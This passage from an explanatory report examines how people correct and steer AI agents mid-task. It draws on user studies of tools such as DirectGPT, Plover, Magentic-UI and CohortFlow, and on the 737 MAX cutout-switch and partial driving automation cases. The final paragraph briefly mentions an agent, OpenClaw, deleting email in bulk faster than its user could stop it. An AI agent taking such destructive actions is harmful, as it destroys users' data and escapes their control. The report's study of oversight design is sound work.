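The same problem affects agents that save notes for later sessions. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) describes how users' claims, saved in agents' notes, distorted the agents' later work. Correcting the notes reduced failures on later tasks from 35% to 30% in one agent system, and worked better than having the user take the claim back in conversation.

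Better training may close much of the gap. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that models keep their ability in long conversations but misread what the user wants, and reports a method that greatly reduces the drop in performance. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (*Found in Conversation*, 2026) trained small models to recover 92% to 100% of their single-message performance. If large commercial models reach the same level, convenience will be a stronger reason to edit old messages than answer quality.

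### Pointing at the error or describing it

Users can fix local errors faster when they can select the part they want to change. The clearest comparison comes from *DirectGPT* (Masson, Malacria and colleagues, 2023), an interface in which users select words, lines of code or shapes in a drawing and then type a short instruction. For selected text, the program sends the model the surrounding passage with an instruction to rewrite only the selection, then pastes the result back, so the rest of the text can't change.

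Twelve people each used DirectGPT and a copy of ChatGPT, both running the same GPT-3.5 model, for a total of 288 editing tasks. They averaged 56 seconds per task with DirectGPT and 1 minute 57 seconds with the chat. They reached the three-minute limit in 8% of tasks with DirectGPT and 35% with the chat. Participants, not the researchers, rated how close the results came to the target, giving DirectGPT 4.8 out of 5 and the chat 3.9.

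The benefit was large for text and drawings. For code, people finished 27 seconds sooner, but their ratings hardly differed, perhaps because parts of code are easy to identify in words, such as "the first inner loop". The test also favoured DirectGPT, since three out of every four tasks called for local changes. For the other tasks, such as putting a whole passage into the future tense, all the participants typed an instruction without selecting anything. GPT-3.5 also misunderstood requests that current models would handle easily. When some participants asked it to remove a smiley's nose, it often removed the eyes too.

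*Enhancing Generative AI Image Refinement with Scribbles and Annotations* (2026) found a similar pattern in image editing. People who drew on the picture changed an object's orientation in 17 seconds on average, compared with 30 seconds for those who typed. Participants preferred typing for broad changes, such as lighting or overall colour.

Knowing that the rest of the text is unchanged matters more than speed. One DirectGPT participant said it was "basically impossible" to check a text the chat had rewritten, because any sentence might have changed. Users have good reason to check. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) had models make pairs of opposite edits that should have restored the original document, such as splitting an account ledger by category and merging it again. After 20 edits, three leading models of early 2026 had corrupted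 25% of the content on average. Giving the models tools for editing files did not help. These edits transformed whole documents and were demanding, so changing one date should do much less damage. But the errors were scattered and silent, and a user who checked only the requested change would have missed them.

Despite these advantages, most people correct errors by typing another message. Barry and Hines (2026), in *Mutable Transcripts*, asked 17 people, nearly all technology professionals, how they fix mistakes in chats. Sixteen sent a follow-up and 12 copied and changed an earlier prompt, but only six edited the earlier message directly. They then tried a chat in which a typed request rewrites the whole conversation, so that "Sorry, I meant Iceland, not Ireland" changes the original question and all the answers. Participants rated it clearer and easier than ordinary chat, and 15 said they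 would probably use it.

Barry and Hines measured opinions and did not test whether later answers improved. Some participants disliked losing the original text and asked for a way to compare versions or go back, like the arrows that ChatGPT removed. Because a model does the rewriting, the user also has to trust it not to change anything else. DirectGPT avoids this problem.

### Will better models make repair unnecessary?

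For any given task, better models make partial repair less valuable. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, a fifty-step task takes an average of about 53 steps with full reruns and 50 with repairs, and few people would learn a new control to save three steps.

But people give better models longer tasks. If the error rate falls from 5% to 0.5% while the task grows from 50 steps to 500, rerunning takes about 6,130 steps and repairing takes about 503, which is again a ratio of about twelve to one.

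Whether repair still matters therefore depends on how close people work to the limit of a model's ability. Sinha and colleagues cite the research group METR, which measures progress by the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR found that this length was doubling every seven months. People who delegate tasks of that length discard half of all runs, however good the model becomes, so relying on reruns doubles their cost. People who delegate only tasks the model completes 99% of the time pay about 1% extra and can manage without repairs.

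Agents can also repair their own work, which the formulas leave out. A programming agent that runs tests and fixes what fails is redoing single steps without the user's help. A better travel agent would notice that the train reaches Porto on Friday while the hotel starts on Thursday. But however accurate it was, it couldn't know that the traveller has since decided to skip the river tour. According to The Decoder, Laban expects larger performance drops with users who change their minds partway through than with his simulated users, who never did.

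## Do agents that can be steered produce better results?

Agents that can be steered sometimes produce better results, but less often than the repair calculations suggest. Correcting an agent locally usually saves waiting time and keeps finished work. But few experiments show that people who can steer get better results, and in the best-controlled experiment, people did slightly worse after getting extra fine-grained controls. The biggest gains come from tests in which the helper was one of the tool's designers or a language model with inside information, so the helper accounts for part of those gains.

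### Giving people finer controls

*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* tested AMBIPOM, a planning tool that shows a plan as a diagram of linked steps. Users had to repair faulty plans for answering questions such as how many chapters the Harry Potter books have on average. *MUSE* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) asked people to supervise an agent that built statistical models, for example to predict which customers would cancel a subscription. *Cocoa* (2024) had scientists and an agent share a research plan inside a document, where either could take on a step.

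| Tool | What it offered | Comparison | People | Correct results | Time | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMBIPOM, in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* | Feedback on selected steps, merging and splitting steps | Same tool with only whole-plan feedback and single-step edits | 13, using both | 33 of 52 tasks, against 37 | 8.3 minutes per task, against 8.2 | Mental effort of editing 3.9 out of 7, against 4.4 |
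| MUSE, in Chen, Tong and colleagues | Repair and checking tools attached to each step | Summaries and warnings without those tools | 5 in each group | 9 of 10 tasks, against 9 | 17 minutes per task, against 18.6 | Ratings differed across the three groups |
| MUSE again | As above | Raw logs and a chat | 5 in each group | 9 of 10 tasks, against 5 | 17 minutes per task, against 26 | As above |
| *Cocoa* | Editing and reassigning steps, editing their outputs | Chat beside the same document editor | 16, using both | Not graded | About 25 minutes in both | Ease of use 4 out of 5, against 4.5 |

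The AMBIPOM comparison isolates the effect of the extra controls fairly well, because the two versions looked alike and every participant used both, with about half starting on each. A gap of four tasks could easily be due to chance. But the basic version already gave people enough control by letting them add, delete and rewrite single steps, so the study is weak evidence about what happens when a product removes those basic controls.

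With the full set of controls, people made about 45 edits per task instead of 30 in the same time, but their answers were no better. They found the work easier, especially when a model did the merging and splitting for them. They also checked intermediate results less as the session went on, and toward the end they accepted answers that merely looked plausible.

In the MUSE study, people who saw only the agent's raw logs succeeded on half their tasks, while those who got summaries and warnings but no repair tools succeeded on nine out of ten. Adding repair tools left the success rate unchanged and saved a minute and a half, a difference that could easily be chance. The improvement in success rate is also uncertain, because a gap that large would turn up in about one experiment in seven even if the interfaces made no difference.

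People with MUSE's repair tools fixed an average of 2.8 flagged problems, compared with 0.8 for people who saw the warnings but had to make fixes in a separate editor. They mostly acted on warnings with an obvious remedy, such as a warning that a model had been tested on only one split of the data. Warnings that the agent had made unchecked assumptions about the data were far more common but led to few revisions. MUSE also described the workflow differently from the comparison tool and wrote checking scripts on request, so even the difference in repairs cannot be attributed to one control alone.

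Scientists using Cocoa found the agent easier to steer than in chat, with a median rating of 4 out of 5 instead of 3, but they rated its output no more useful. The biggest difference was in how they spent their time. Passive reading of output fell from 54% of the session to 34%, and editing output rose from 3% to 15%. Cocoa's whole layout also differed from the chat tool's, so the controls alone may not explain these results. The scientists edited 28 of the 86 plan steps, while programmers in the Waypoint study hardly ever edited a plan directly. Whether people edit a plan by hand seems to depend heavily on the task and on how the tool presents the plan.

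*Beyond Chat and Clicks* (2026) tested DomSteer, which helps people use complicated software by altering its interface while they work. People using DomSteer got every task right in about three minutes, while people with a chat assistant got 92% right in about four. Only the time difference was statistically significant. An agent working alone got 79% right. But the experiment tested assistance more than steering, since the person operated the software throughout.

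None of these studies compared a steerable agent with an accept-or-abort interface. Even the people reading raw logs in the MUSE study could type feedback, though only after the run finished.

### The control or the helper?

Plover, which keeps an agent's plan on screen while the agent clicks and types, produced much more striking figures. Users can type guidance, edit steps that the agent hasn't reached, or draw on a screenshot to show where to click. If the agent repeats the same actions and the screen hardly changes, Plover stops the step and proposes a workaround.

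For the test, the team picked 38 browser and office-program tasks that Claude 4.5 Sonnet had previously failed. This time, the agent completed 12 on its own. Plover's first author then reran the other 26 and stepped in where needed, about twice per task and usually for less than 30 seconds. Seventeen succeeded fully, six succeeded partly, and three still failed.

*Plover* compares these reruns with the agent's first attempt, but some tasks would have succeeded on a second attempt anyway. Twelve tasks, about a third of those recorded as failures, had already succeeded on a fresh attempt without help, although in a different set-up. At that rate, roughly eight or nine of the remaining 26 would have succeeded unaided, and probably fewer, because these had now failed twice. Seventeen succeeded with Plover, so the help probably mattered. In three cases, however, Plover's own recovery step was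 enough, with no correction from the user. *Plover* also calls its result an upper bound, because the user was a designer who knew exactly what the tool could do.

*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an agent whose users can edit its plan, take over its browser and approve risky actions. The team measured the value of that help on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, using a language model in place of the user. The agent alone answered 30% correctly. With a simulated user that had background information on each question, including a human-written plan for solving it, the agent answered 52% correctly.

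That is about 35 more correct answers. But in 18% of tasks, or about 29, the agent produced no answer and the simulated user supplied one, so most of the improvement could have come from those answers. A simulated user with a stronger model and no background information raised the score to 43%. *Magentic-UI* treats these gains as a lower bound because real people can step in at any time, while the simulated user mostly waited to be asked. But real people also rarely have a written solution to hand.

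*CowPilot* (2025) describes a web agent that shares the work with its user. Three of the paper's authors acted as the users on 27 web tasks, but unlike most of these studies, it also had people do the tasks with no agent. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether steering improved the agent's work or just let a capable person do it.

### What the system has to remember

A correction can stay local only if the system can identify which finished work is still valid. *CohortFlow* (Chen, Serapio and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes an agent that selects patients from hospital records for clinical studies. A user asks for "patients with type 2 diabetes or hypertension", then adds that the patients must be under 40.

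After the first request, CohortFlow stores the conversation and a structured version of the request, in which each condition has a permanent label: p₁ for diabetes, p₂ for hypertension, and g₁ for "p₁ or p₂". It also stores the list of patients who meet each condition, a graph of which results depend on which others, and a fingerprint of every computation, made from the operation, its inputs and its settings.

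When the correction arrives, the language model writes only the change, which is to add an age condition and join it to the whole request with "and". Ordinary code then merges this into the stored request, giving

(p₁ ∨ p₂) ∧ p₃,

where p₃ means "under 40". The diabetes and hypertension searches still have the same labels and fingerprints, so the system reuses their results. It has to run only the age search and the final combination. If the model had rewritten the whole request, it might have worded the diabetes condition slightly differently, and the system could no longer have recognised the old result as an answer to the same question.

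The position of the new condition matters as much as its content. If the model had attached the age limit to hypertension alone, the request would have become p₁ ∨ (p₂ ∧ p₃), and 70-year-olds with diabetes would have stayed in the study. Both searches would still have been correct, but the model would have combined them incorrectly.

CohortFlow reuses a result only if its computation is unchanged, the result is still available, and everything it depends on is also reusable. In one test, a user allowed 14 days instead of 7 between a high potassium reading and a procedure to drain fluid from the abdomen. The system kept the results of its searches for the readings and the procedures, and recomputed only the comparison of dates. In another test, the user raised the potassium threshold, and the system redid the potassium search and everything that relied on it, regardless of the order in which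 it had originally done the work.

Corrections can also arrive while the agent is busy. CohortFlow lets the current action reach a safe stopping point, then applies the corrections one at a time, updating the request with each one before interpreting the next. Otherwise, "make that 50 instead" could refer to an age limit that an earlier correction has not yet added.

Plover has a simpler rule. A correction can change only the steps still to come. This protects completed work without a dependency graph, but if a finished step was wrong, the agent has to add a new step to correct it.

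Searching a database twice does no harm, unlike booking a hotel twice. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) therefore sorts an agent's actions into four classes. Some change nothing, such as looking up a train time. Some have an exact inverse, such as creating a file, which the agent can undo by deleting it. The agent can only compensate for others, for example by cancelling a ticket for a fee or sending a second email to correct the first. The rest are irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a file. To accept a correction during the trip to Portugal, an agent would need a log of each booking, its class and how to cancel it.

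One method looks for the earliest action that conflicts with a new instruction and is hard to undo. It reverses or compensates for the work from that point on, then has the agent replan from there. Once the agent has bought a ticket, no method can avoid the cancellation fee. Designers can reduce the problem only by changing the actions themselves, for instance by holding a booking before paying for it or leaving irreversible steps until last.

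### Correcting locally or starting again

CohortFlow offers the cleanest comparison of the two approaches because it gave the same small model the same requests and varied only whether the model wrote just the change or rewrote everything. Quality was practically equal over 126 corrections, with local correction scoring 77.0 out of 100 and rewriting 76.4 on a measure that penalises both missed and invented conditions.

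Local correction was much faster, taking 17 seconds instead of 49 when the agent had finished, and 39 instead of 70 when it was still working. However, the model read and wrote 16.5% more text in total because it had to read the stored request before changing it.

Local correction also seemed worse at taking all the criteria into account together. In the 35 cases where the comparison was possible, it combined "and" and "or" correctly 86% of the time, compared with 94% for rewriting. When a correction was ambiguous, the local method asked what the user meant in one of eight cases, while the rewriting method asked in four of the eight. Both samples are small, and the first difference is not statistically significant. The errors are consistent with the design, though, since a model that writes only a change has less need to rework how the parts fit together. No clinicians took part, and the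 researchers wrote the corrections themselves, using criteria from real trials.

Zhai and colleagues ran a similar comparison on agents that planned events, arranged travel or published reports. The tools were simulated, and a user changed the instructions midway. Another language model graded the results, and the table shows averages over 144 runs per method.

| How the agent handles the new instruction | Quality out of 5 | Finished steps discarded | Total steps |
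|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 1.99 | 0 | 22.9 |
| Adds it to the instructions and carries on | 2.78 | 0 | 28.2 |
| Goes back to the first conflict | 3.07 | 0.8 | 27.6 |
| Undoes everything and starts again | 3.17 | 11.4 | 30.2 |
| Knows it from the beginning | 3.79 | 0 | 18.0 |

Zhai and colleagues emphasise that going back to the first conflict discards about one-fifteenth as many finished steps as a restart, for nearly the same quality. But adapting to the change used up most of that saving, so the total number of steps fell by only 9%, and the amount of text the model processed rose by 17%. The last row shows that however the agent handled the change, it did worse than an agent that had the full instructions from the start.

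Typing a correction to an agent that has no special way of handling it roughly amounts to adding the new instruction and carrying on. This worked as well as going back when the instruction only added something, scoring 3.63 against 3.60. When the instruction ruled something out, it scored 1.92 against 2.72, because the forbidden work was still in place. "Also book a river tour" is therefore much safer to type during a run than "no hotels by the station". The advantage of going back also depended on the model and almost vanished with GPT-4o-mini.

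Local revision, which changes only the selected part of a plan, can do considerably worse than revising the whole plan. In addition to its user study, *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* gave a model 1,150 deliberately broken plans and a description of each repair. The researchers also ran the plans for mathematics problems, which led to the right answer 84% of the time after whole-plan revision and 55% after local revision. The two methods performed similarly when one step needed rewording, but when a step was missing, whole-plan revision succeeded in 86% of cases and local revision in 13%.

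Part of the reason is that the model doing the local revision was given only the selected steps. Showing it the rest of the plan, still locked, raised its average to 66%. Locking also added little protection, because even whole-plan revisions left at least 97% of the other steps unchanged on average for every kind of repair. These plans were short, and revising a long document as a whole may cause more unwanted changes.

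The same study then tested both kinds of revision on 51 plans that GPT-3.5 Turbo had got wrong on its own. Whole-plan revision corrected 20 of them, and local revision corrected one. A model also had to choose which part to revise, which a person might do better, but the faults were often spread across the plan, so there was no single part to fix. *Plover* had the same limit. In two of its three unrecovered tasks, a bad initial plan had already affected later steps.

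### What goes wrong when people steer

In an early trial of Plover with six people, participants struggled to follow how the plan changed, and several were unsure how drawing on a screenshot would affect it. In response, the designers added a side-by-side view of the old and new plans and a branching history of versions, but they have not tested whether these help users keep track. Cocoa had a related problem. It replaced outdated steps when it revised a plan, and some scientists wanted branching so they could refer back to the old steps.

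Users may also be unable to tell whether an instruction has taken effect. Twelve people tried Magentic-UI on everyday tasks such as ordering a pizza and pricing aquarium passes, and ten changed the plan during a run, with mixed success. Three were disappointed that the agent did not adopt their changes. One said the agent "wasn't ... flexible" about an option they had added. Three wanted plan changes to be easier to see, and four wanted to be able to rerun from a finished step.

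Showing users that the agent has understood them also takes up their attention. Three of the Magentic-UI participants found it excessive to have to approve a change they had requested themselves. But four wanted approval prompts to offer a third option besides yes and no, which would let users make corrections in the prompt itself.

When a user takes over from an agent, the agent's plan can become out of date. Plover gives users direct access to the agent's screen, but it does not update the plan to reflect what they do. If a user fills in a form field, the plan may still include that step.

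People can also choose the wrong control for a repair. One AMBIPOM participant avoided having the model revise the whole plan, which they compared to "rolling a dice", because they feared it would ruin good steps. In the tests on broken plans, however, revising the whole plan was the more reliable method and rarely changed the good steps. The fear is still reasonable for someone who can't easily see what the model changed.

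Finally, a plan on the screen can look sounder than it is. When *Plover*'s system reconstructed plans for 25 recorded workflows, the agent could carry out 97% of the planned steps, but the plans covered only 62% of the phases in the original work. A user who reads such a plan line by line will find little to correct, because the main problem is the phases it leaves out.

### Small studies by the people who built the tools

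In all these user studies, the designers of the new tool also tested it, and they usually chose the tasks. In the *InterDeepResearch* (2026) study of a steerable research agent, 15 frequent users of such tools got a tour of its features and then compared it with their memories of their favourite product. People in that position tend to be polite, and the study can't show whether they would have produced a better report with the other product. In *AgentClick*, Zhuang, Xing and Zhang (2026) use three worked examples to demonstrate a tool for editing an agent's emails and plans, and they state that these are not a controlled user study.

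Some studies also measure only something close to steering. Eight people using the interface in *AgentGUI* (2026) took an average of 90 seconds to answer questions about an agent's finished runs, compared with 145 seconds with an existing tool. That helps anyone who has to find a mistake, but nobody in the test had to correct one.

Users' ratings are the least trustworthy evidence that steering improves results. MUSE users felt much more in control than people who had only summaries and warnings, but the two groups succeeded equally often. AMBIPOM's extra features made editing feel easier but did not improve the answers. That result is more convincing than a favourable one would have been, because the researchers had predicted that the advanced controls would produce better plans.

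The studies may also underestimate the benefits of steering. Most participants had used the tool for less than two hours. In the Cocoa lab sessions, scientists handed nearly every step to the agent, partly out of curiosity and partly because they had little time. When seven of them used it for a week on their own projects, they kept more steps for themselves, especially those that involved arguments, experiments and new ideas.

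The AMBIPOM and Magentic-UI experiments are also limited by their use of GPT-4o, because better models make fewer of the mistakes that participants were correcting. In the AMBIPOM tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 51 faulty plans out of 200, GPT-4o-mini 28 and GPT-5-mini only 5. People given today's best agents and the same short tasks would probably have even less to fix.

But seven of the 12 people who tried Magentic-UI edited its plan before the agent had made any mistake, mostly to add preferences. They would have needed to do this even with a better model. The questions in GAIA and the AMBIPOM study have one right answer or a narrow range of acceptable ones, so they leave almost no room for this kind of steering. These experiments hardly measured whether it leads to trips, reports or designs that suit people better.

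## What happens when an operator can only switch automation off?

The experiments with AI agents did not compare a steerable agent with one that people could only stop, but aviation offers a real case of losing finer control. On the 737 MAX, Boeing removed the pilots' option to switch off only the automatic part of one system. In March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 had to switch off that whole system to stop a fault. They could not recover, and all 157 people on board died. People still dispute how much the missing option mattered, partly because Boeing's checklist did not tell pilots to use it even on the older aircraft.

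### The switches

A 737's horizontal tail, or stabilizer, tilts as a whole. Its angle sets the pitch the aircraft holds when nobody is pushing or pulling on the control column, and pilots call adjusting this angle "trimming". An electric motor moves the stabilizer on commands from the flight computers or from thumb switches on the pilots' control wheels. Without the motor, pilots have to trim by turning a separate wheel that moves the stabilizer through cables.

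On the Boeing 737, pilots can use two cutout switches between their seats if the stabilizer moves when it shouldn't. On the 737 NG, the generation before the MAX, one switch blocked the computers' commands and the other blocked the pilots' thumb switches, so a pilot could stop a faulty computer and still trim electrically. On the MAX, either switch stops all electric trim, so a pilot who cuts off the computer has only the hand wheel. The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), describes both designs in its rule on the changes required before the MAX could fly again. Pilots had little chance to notice the difference earlier. Baker and Gates (2019), in *Boeing altered key switches in 737 Max cockpit*, found that the FAA's original list of differences between the two models mentioned the switches' new labels but not their new functions.

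The MAX also had new software, called MCAS, which tilted the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high for the oncoming air. The first version relied on one sensor at a time. To make MCAS work, Boeing weakened a second partial override. On earlier 737s, pulling the column back interrupts any nose-down trim, so the pilot doesn't have to find a switch or diagnose anything. But MCAS was meant for moments when a pilot was pulling back too far, so the pull would have cancelled it. The FAA explains that the MAX therefore disables this interruption while MCAS is moving the tail.

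### Flight 302

Shortly after take-off, flight 302's left sensor began giving false readings. MCAS acted on these readings once the crew had retracted the wing flaps. The table shows the stabilizer's position from that moment. Lower numbers mean more nose-down, and the take-off setting was 5.6. Most of the figures come from *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*, in which BEA, France's air accident bureau, comments on the Ethiopian investigation.

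| Minutes and seconds after MCAS first acts | Event | Stabilizer position afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | MCAS moves the tail for nine seconds, from 4.6 units | 2.1 |
| 0:14 | The captain trims nose-up with the thumb switch for two seconds | 2.3 |
| 0:22 | MCAS acts again, and the captain stops and reverses the movement with nine seconds of thumb trim | 2.3 |
| About 0:38 | The crew flips the cutout switches | 2.3 |
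| 0:43 | MCAS sends a third command, which has no effect | 2.3 |
| 1:47 to 1:56 | The first officer tries to trim by hand and reports that it isn't working | 2.3 |
| About 3:11 | The crew restores electric power and trims nose-up twice, briefly | 2.3 |
| 3:21 | MCAS moves the tail for five seconds | 1.0 |
| 3:44 | The recordings end | |

The cutout switches worked, since the third MCAS command did not move the tail. But they left the tail at half the setting it had before MCAS first acted, and they disconnected the motor that could have moved it back. The pilots pulled on the column for the next two and a half minutes with an average force of 94 pounds (43 kg). Meanwhile, the engines stayed near take-off thrust, and the aircraft accelerated past its maximum operating speed of 340 knots.

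That speed made the remaining control, the hand wheel, harder to turn, because air presses harder on a badly trimmed tail as an aircraft flies faster. The FAA attributes the high forces on flight 302's wheel to this combination of speed and bad trim. By then, the crew could get the motor back only by restoring power to all electric trim, which also brought back MCAS.

### Would the old switches have saved the flight?

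On earlier Boeing 737s, pilots could switch off automatic trim and keep adjusting the stabilizer with the thumb switches on the control wheel. On the 737 MAX, either cutoff switch disabled both. MCAS, an automatic trim system, contributed to the crash of a Lion Air 737 MAX in October 2018. Peter Lemme, a former Boeing flight-controls engineer, told The Seattle Times that if Boeing had kept the older wiring, it could then have told pilots to turn off only the automatic trim and keep using their thumb switches. He had "no doubt" that this would have saved the Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX that crashed in March 2019.

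A rough calculation supports him. The captain's nine-second press undid about seven seconds of MCAS movement. MCAS had moved the tail 2.5 units in its first nine seconds, so the press moved it back about 1.9 units. At that rate, the captain would have needed only another 11 seconds of pressing to bring the tail back to 4.6, and the crew flew for more than two minutes with the motor disconnected. This assumes the motor could have moved the tail just as fast at the plane's higher speed.

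But published procedure already told crews of the older aircraft to flip both switches. A veteran 737 test pilot and Dennis Tajer, a 737 captain and spokesman for the pilots' union at American Airlines, told Baker and Gates that they could think of no procedure that used only one. Lemme concedes the point on his blog, Satcom Guru, though he thinks switching off automatic trim alone would have been better than resorting to the hand wheel. A crew that faced the same fault with the older switches and followed the checklist would have lost electric trim, as flight 302's crew did.

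Boeing used the same procedure to justify the rewiring. Crews were supposed to flip both switches anyway, so the company gave both the same function, and it kept two to keep the cockpit familiar. In KUOW's *Old 737 switch could have saved Ethiopian flight, engineer says*, Boeing insists that the correct response is the same however the switches are wired.

This objection is weaker against Lemme's proposal than against the claim that the old switches alone would have saved the flight. Boeing can change a checklist much faster than it can rewire a fleet, and it sent pilots instructions about MCAS after the Lion Air crash. Because of the new wiring, those instructions could not include "switch off the automatic trim and keep your own". Still, instructions help only if pilots understand them, and BEA criticises Ethiopian Airlines for distributing the MCAS information solely through a document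 system that could not show whether crews had understood it.

There is also some reason to doubt that the captain would have used electric trim for long enough. It was available for the first 38 seconds, and the captain used it for 11 of them. When power returned at the end, the crew made only two short inputs in the ten seconds before MCAS moved the tail again. Crews in the investigation's simulator sessions, by contrast, felt it was instinctive to trim until they had relieved the force on the column. BEA accepts the Ethiopian investigators' findings on MCAS but also lists insufficient use of electric trim and the failure to reduce thrust as contributing factors.

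It is also unfair to judge the captain's trimming as if MCAS had been a one-time fault, because on the original MAX each press of the thumb switch reset MCAS, which could act again five seconds later. With the automatic commands blocked, the captain would have had no new nose-down movement to counter while trimming.

Another crew did recover without the older switches. They were flying the aircraft that Lion Air lost in October 2018, on the flight before the crash, and faced the same kind of sensor fault. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, they countered several nose-down movements with electric trim before using the cutout switches. They landed safely. Boeing mentioned in a note near the end of its checklist that electric trim could relieve the forces before the crew cut the power. One safe flight under different conditions doesn't prove that the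 order decided the outcome, but it does show that a crew could survive an MCAS fault with the MAX's coarse switches.

Flight 302 therefore supports only a fairly narrow conclusion. The crew stopped the faulty automation with a control that also disabled their best tool for undoing its effects, and they appear to have switched the automation back on because they needed that tool. Whether they would have recovered with the older switches depends on what Boeing would have told pilots to do, and on how long the captain would have kept trimming.

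### The case for a single off switch

Doug Moss, an aviation consultant and former airline pilot, thought Boeing's simpler arrangement made sense in an emergency. With 80 to 100 pounds of force on the column, Moss told Baker and Gates, "your troubleshooting techniques are very weak." When the switches have separate functions, a pilot who flips only one has to know which source is at fault. If the motor itself has failed, blocking the computers' commands doesn't help, and the pilot loses time finding that out. On the MAX, a pilot who flips only one switch by mistake still stops the motor from moving the tail.

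The older wiring could have offered the same quick stop, though. A pilot could flip both switches without diagnosing anything, then restore only the thumb switches once the tail had stopped moving, although no published procedure seems to have included this second step. Simplicity is therefore a good argument for a procedure that starts by cutting everything, but a weaker one for wiring that prevents pilots from restoring only the part that works.

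The FAA did not require Boeing to restore the old design. Many commenters on its proposed rule asked for separate switches, and some wanted a dedicated off switch for MCAS. The FAA answered that new software made both unnecessary. The revised MCAS compares two sensors and shuts itself down for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time. It acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and it can't move the tail too far for the pilots to hold the nose up with the column alone. Pressing the thumb switches no longer resets it.

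In most failures, the software now turns off the faulty automation and leaves electric trim working, which is what Lemme wanted pilots to be able to do. Pilots lose their thumb switches only if they use the cutout switches, which should rarely be necessary. The FAA also tested the hand wheel with people of different sizes and strengths, at speeds up to the aircraft's operating limit, and found the forces acceptable. But flight 302 had exceeded that limit, and the new arrangement depends more on the software detecting its own faults. If it misses one, pilots have the same cutout switches as before, which disable electric trim along with the automation.

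### Steering along with the car

Drivers face a milder version of the problem many times a day. Partial driving automation controls a car's speed and keeps it in its lane, but the driver has to supervise. If the car passes a lorry more closely than the driver likes, the driver can nudge the wheel. Lane centering stays on in cars with cooperative steering, but in others the nudge switches it off.

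Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2025), in *Design intent gets lost in translation*, examined whether this difference affects drivers' willingness to steer. They worked with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers. At the time, Ford's and Nissan's systems were cooperative, and Tesla's and General Motors' were not. According to IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*, Tesla's Autopilot turned lane centering off when the driver steered, while General Motors' Super Cruise suspended it and resumed once the driver had finished.

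The study surveyed 1,260 owners online about what they would do in various driving situations. Autobody News' *Cooperative Steering Enhances Driver Safety in Partial Automation* reports that owners whose cars had cooperative steering were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would let go of the wheel in stressful situations. They were also more willing to steer, according to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024).

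Those percentages are relative, so their practical importance depends on how common the behaviour is. If 50 of every 100 owners of non-cooperative systems would take their hands off the wheel, the percentages imply that 26 to 30 of every 100 owners of cooperative systems would too. If only five owners of non-cooperative systems would, the equivalent number is about three.

Mueller suggested that people may hesitate to intervene when doing so turns the system off, because, in a remark quoted by the driver-safety company eDriving, "it's a pain to reactivate the system again and again." The association held regardless of how owners thought their system worked. That fits an explanation based on habit, since people can learn that steering is a nuisance without learning how the designers intended the system to work. But the survey did not test this explanation. Owners also chose their own cars,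 and people who like to keep their hands on the wheel may prefer a Nissan to a Tesla for reasons unrelated to lane centering.

More importantly, the owners only described what they would do, but Autobody News writes about the result as if it were observed behaviour. The same limit applies to the earlier IIHS survey, in which users of Super Cruise and Autopilot were more likely than users of Nissan's system to report activities that took their hands off the wheel or their eyes off the road.

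Drivers' behaviour can change in ways they may not foresee when they answer a survey. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* describes a study that followed people driving with Volvo's Pilot Assist for a month. By the end, they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start. Compared with manual driving, having both hands off the wheel was over 12 times as likely once they were used to the lane centering. The study did not compare cooperative steering with the alternative, so it can't show whether sharing the steering would have slowed the decline in attention. A road study that assigned similar drivers to the two designs could test this.

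IIHS treats cooperative steering as good design. Its *Automation safeguards test and rating protocol* warns that a system that switches off when the driver steers may discourage people from staying physically involved. But this feature alone doesn't determine a system's overall rating. In IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards*, BMW and Ford's hands-free system both receive the top mark for cooperative steering but a poor overall rating because of weaknesses elsewhere. Super Cruise receives a poor mark for cooperative steering but a better overall rating than either. These ratings assess design and don't measure crash rates.

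Tesla has made a different control, the speed setting, coarser. Its Full Self-Driving software, which also requires supervision, used to let drivers set an exact maximum speed. Version 14, which Tesla began releasing in October 2025, replaced that setting with named profiles such as Chill and Hurry, and the software chooses the speed. Tesla presented the profiles as a way to customise driving style. Choosing a profile is simpler than adjusting a number as traffic changes, but a driver who wants to go slightly slower may find one profile too fast and the next too timid. The driver can always brake, but that ends the assistance. If Mueller is right that reactivation is a nuisance, some drivers will tolerate a speed they would previously have lowered. That is a guess, since the IIHS research concerns steering and is not direct evidence about the safety of speed profiles.

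### What carries over to software agents

The strongest parallel with flight 302 is that stopping the automation doesn't undo what it has already done. Suppose an agent arranging the trip to Portugal has booked the wrong hotel and is starting on a restaurant booking that depends on it. If the user presses stop, the agent won't book the restaurant, but the hotel booking will remain, just as the tail stayed where MCAS had left it. If stopping also closes the agent's session and hides the list of what it has booked, the user loses the easiest way to fix the mistake just when they need it. A better stop control would halt new actions but keep the log, the undo function and the user's own access working. The user could then let the agent resume the parts that were going well.

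The driving research suggests a less dramatic problem. If every small correction ends the run and the user has to restart it, some users may tolerate small errors instead. This inference is tentative because it applies car owners' answers about steering to people booking hotels.

The comparison with aviation is imperfect because an aircraft keeps flying and can become harder to control by the second, while a paused travel agent usually stays where it is. Software users can often stop the agent, think for ten minutes and then make a precise correction, so Moss's argument against troubleshooting under pressure is much weaker for them. It still applies when an agent acts faster than a person can read, as when the OpenClaw agent was deleting email in bulk. In such cases, the user first needs a stop that works immediately, and finer controls become useful afterwards.

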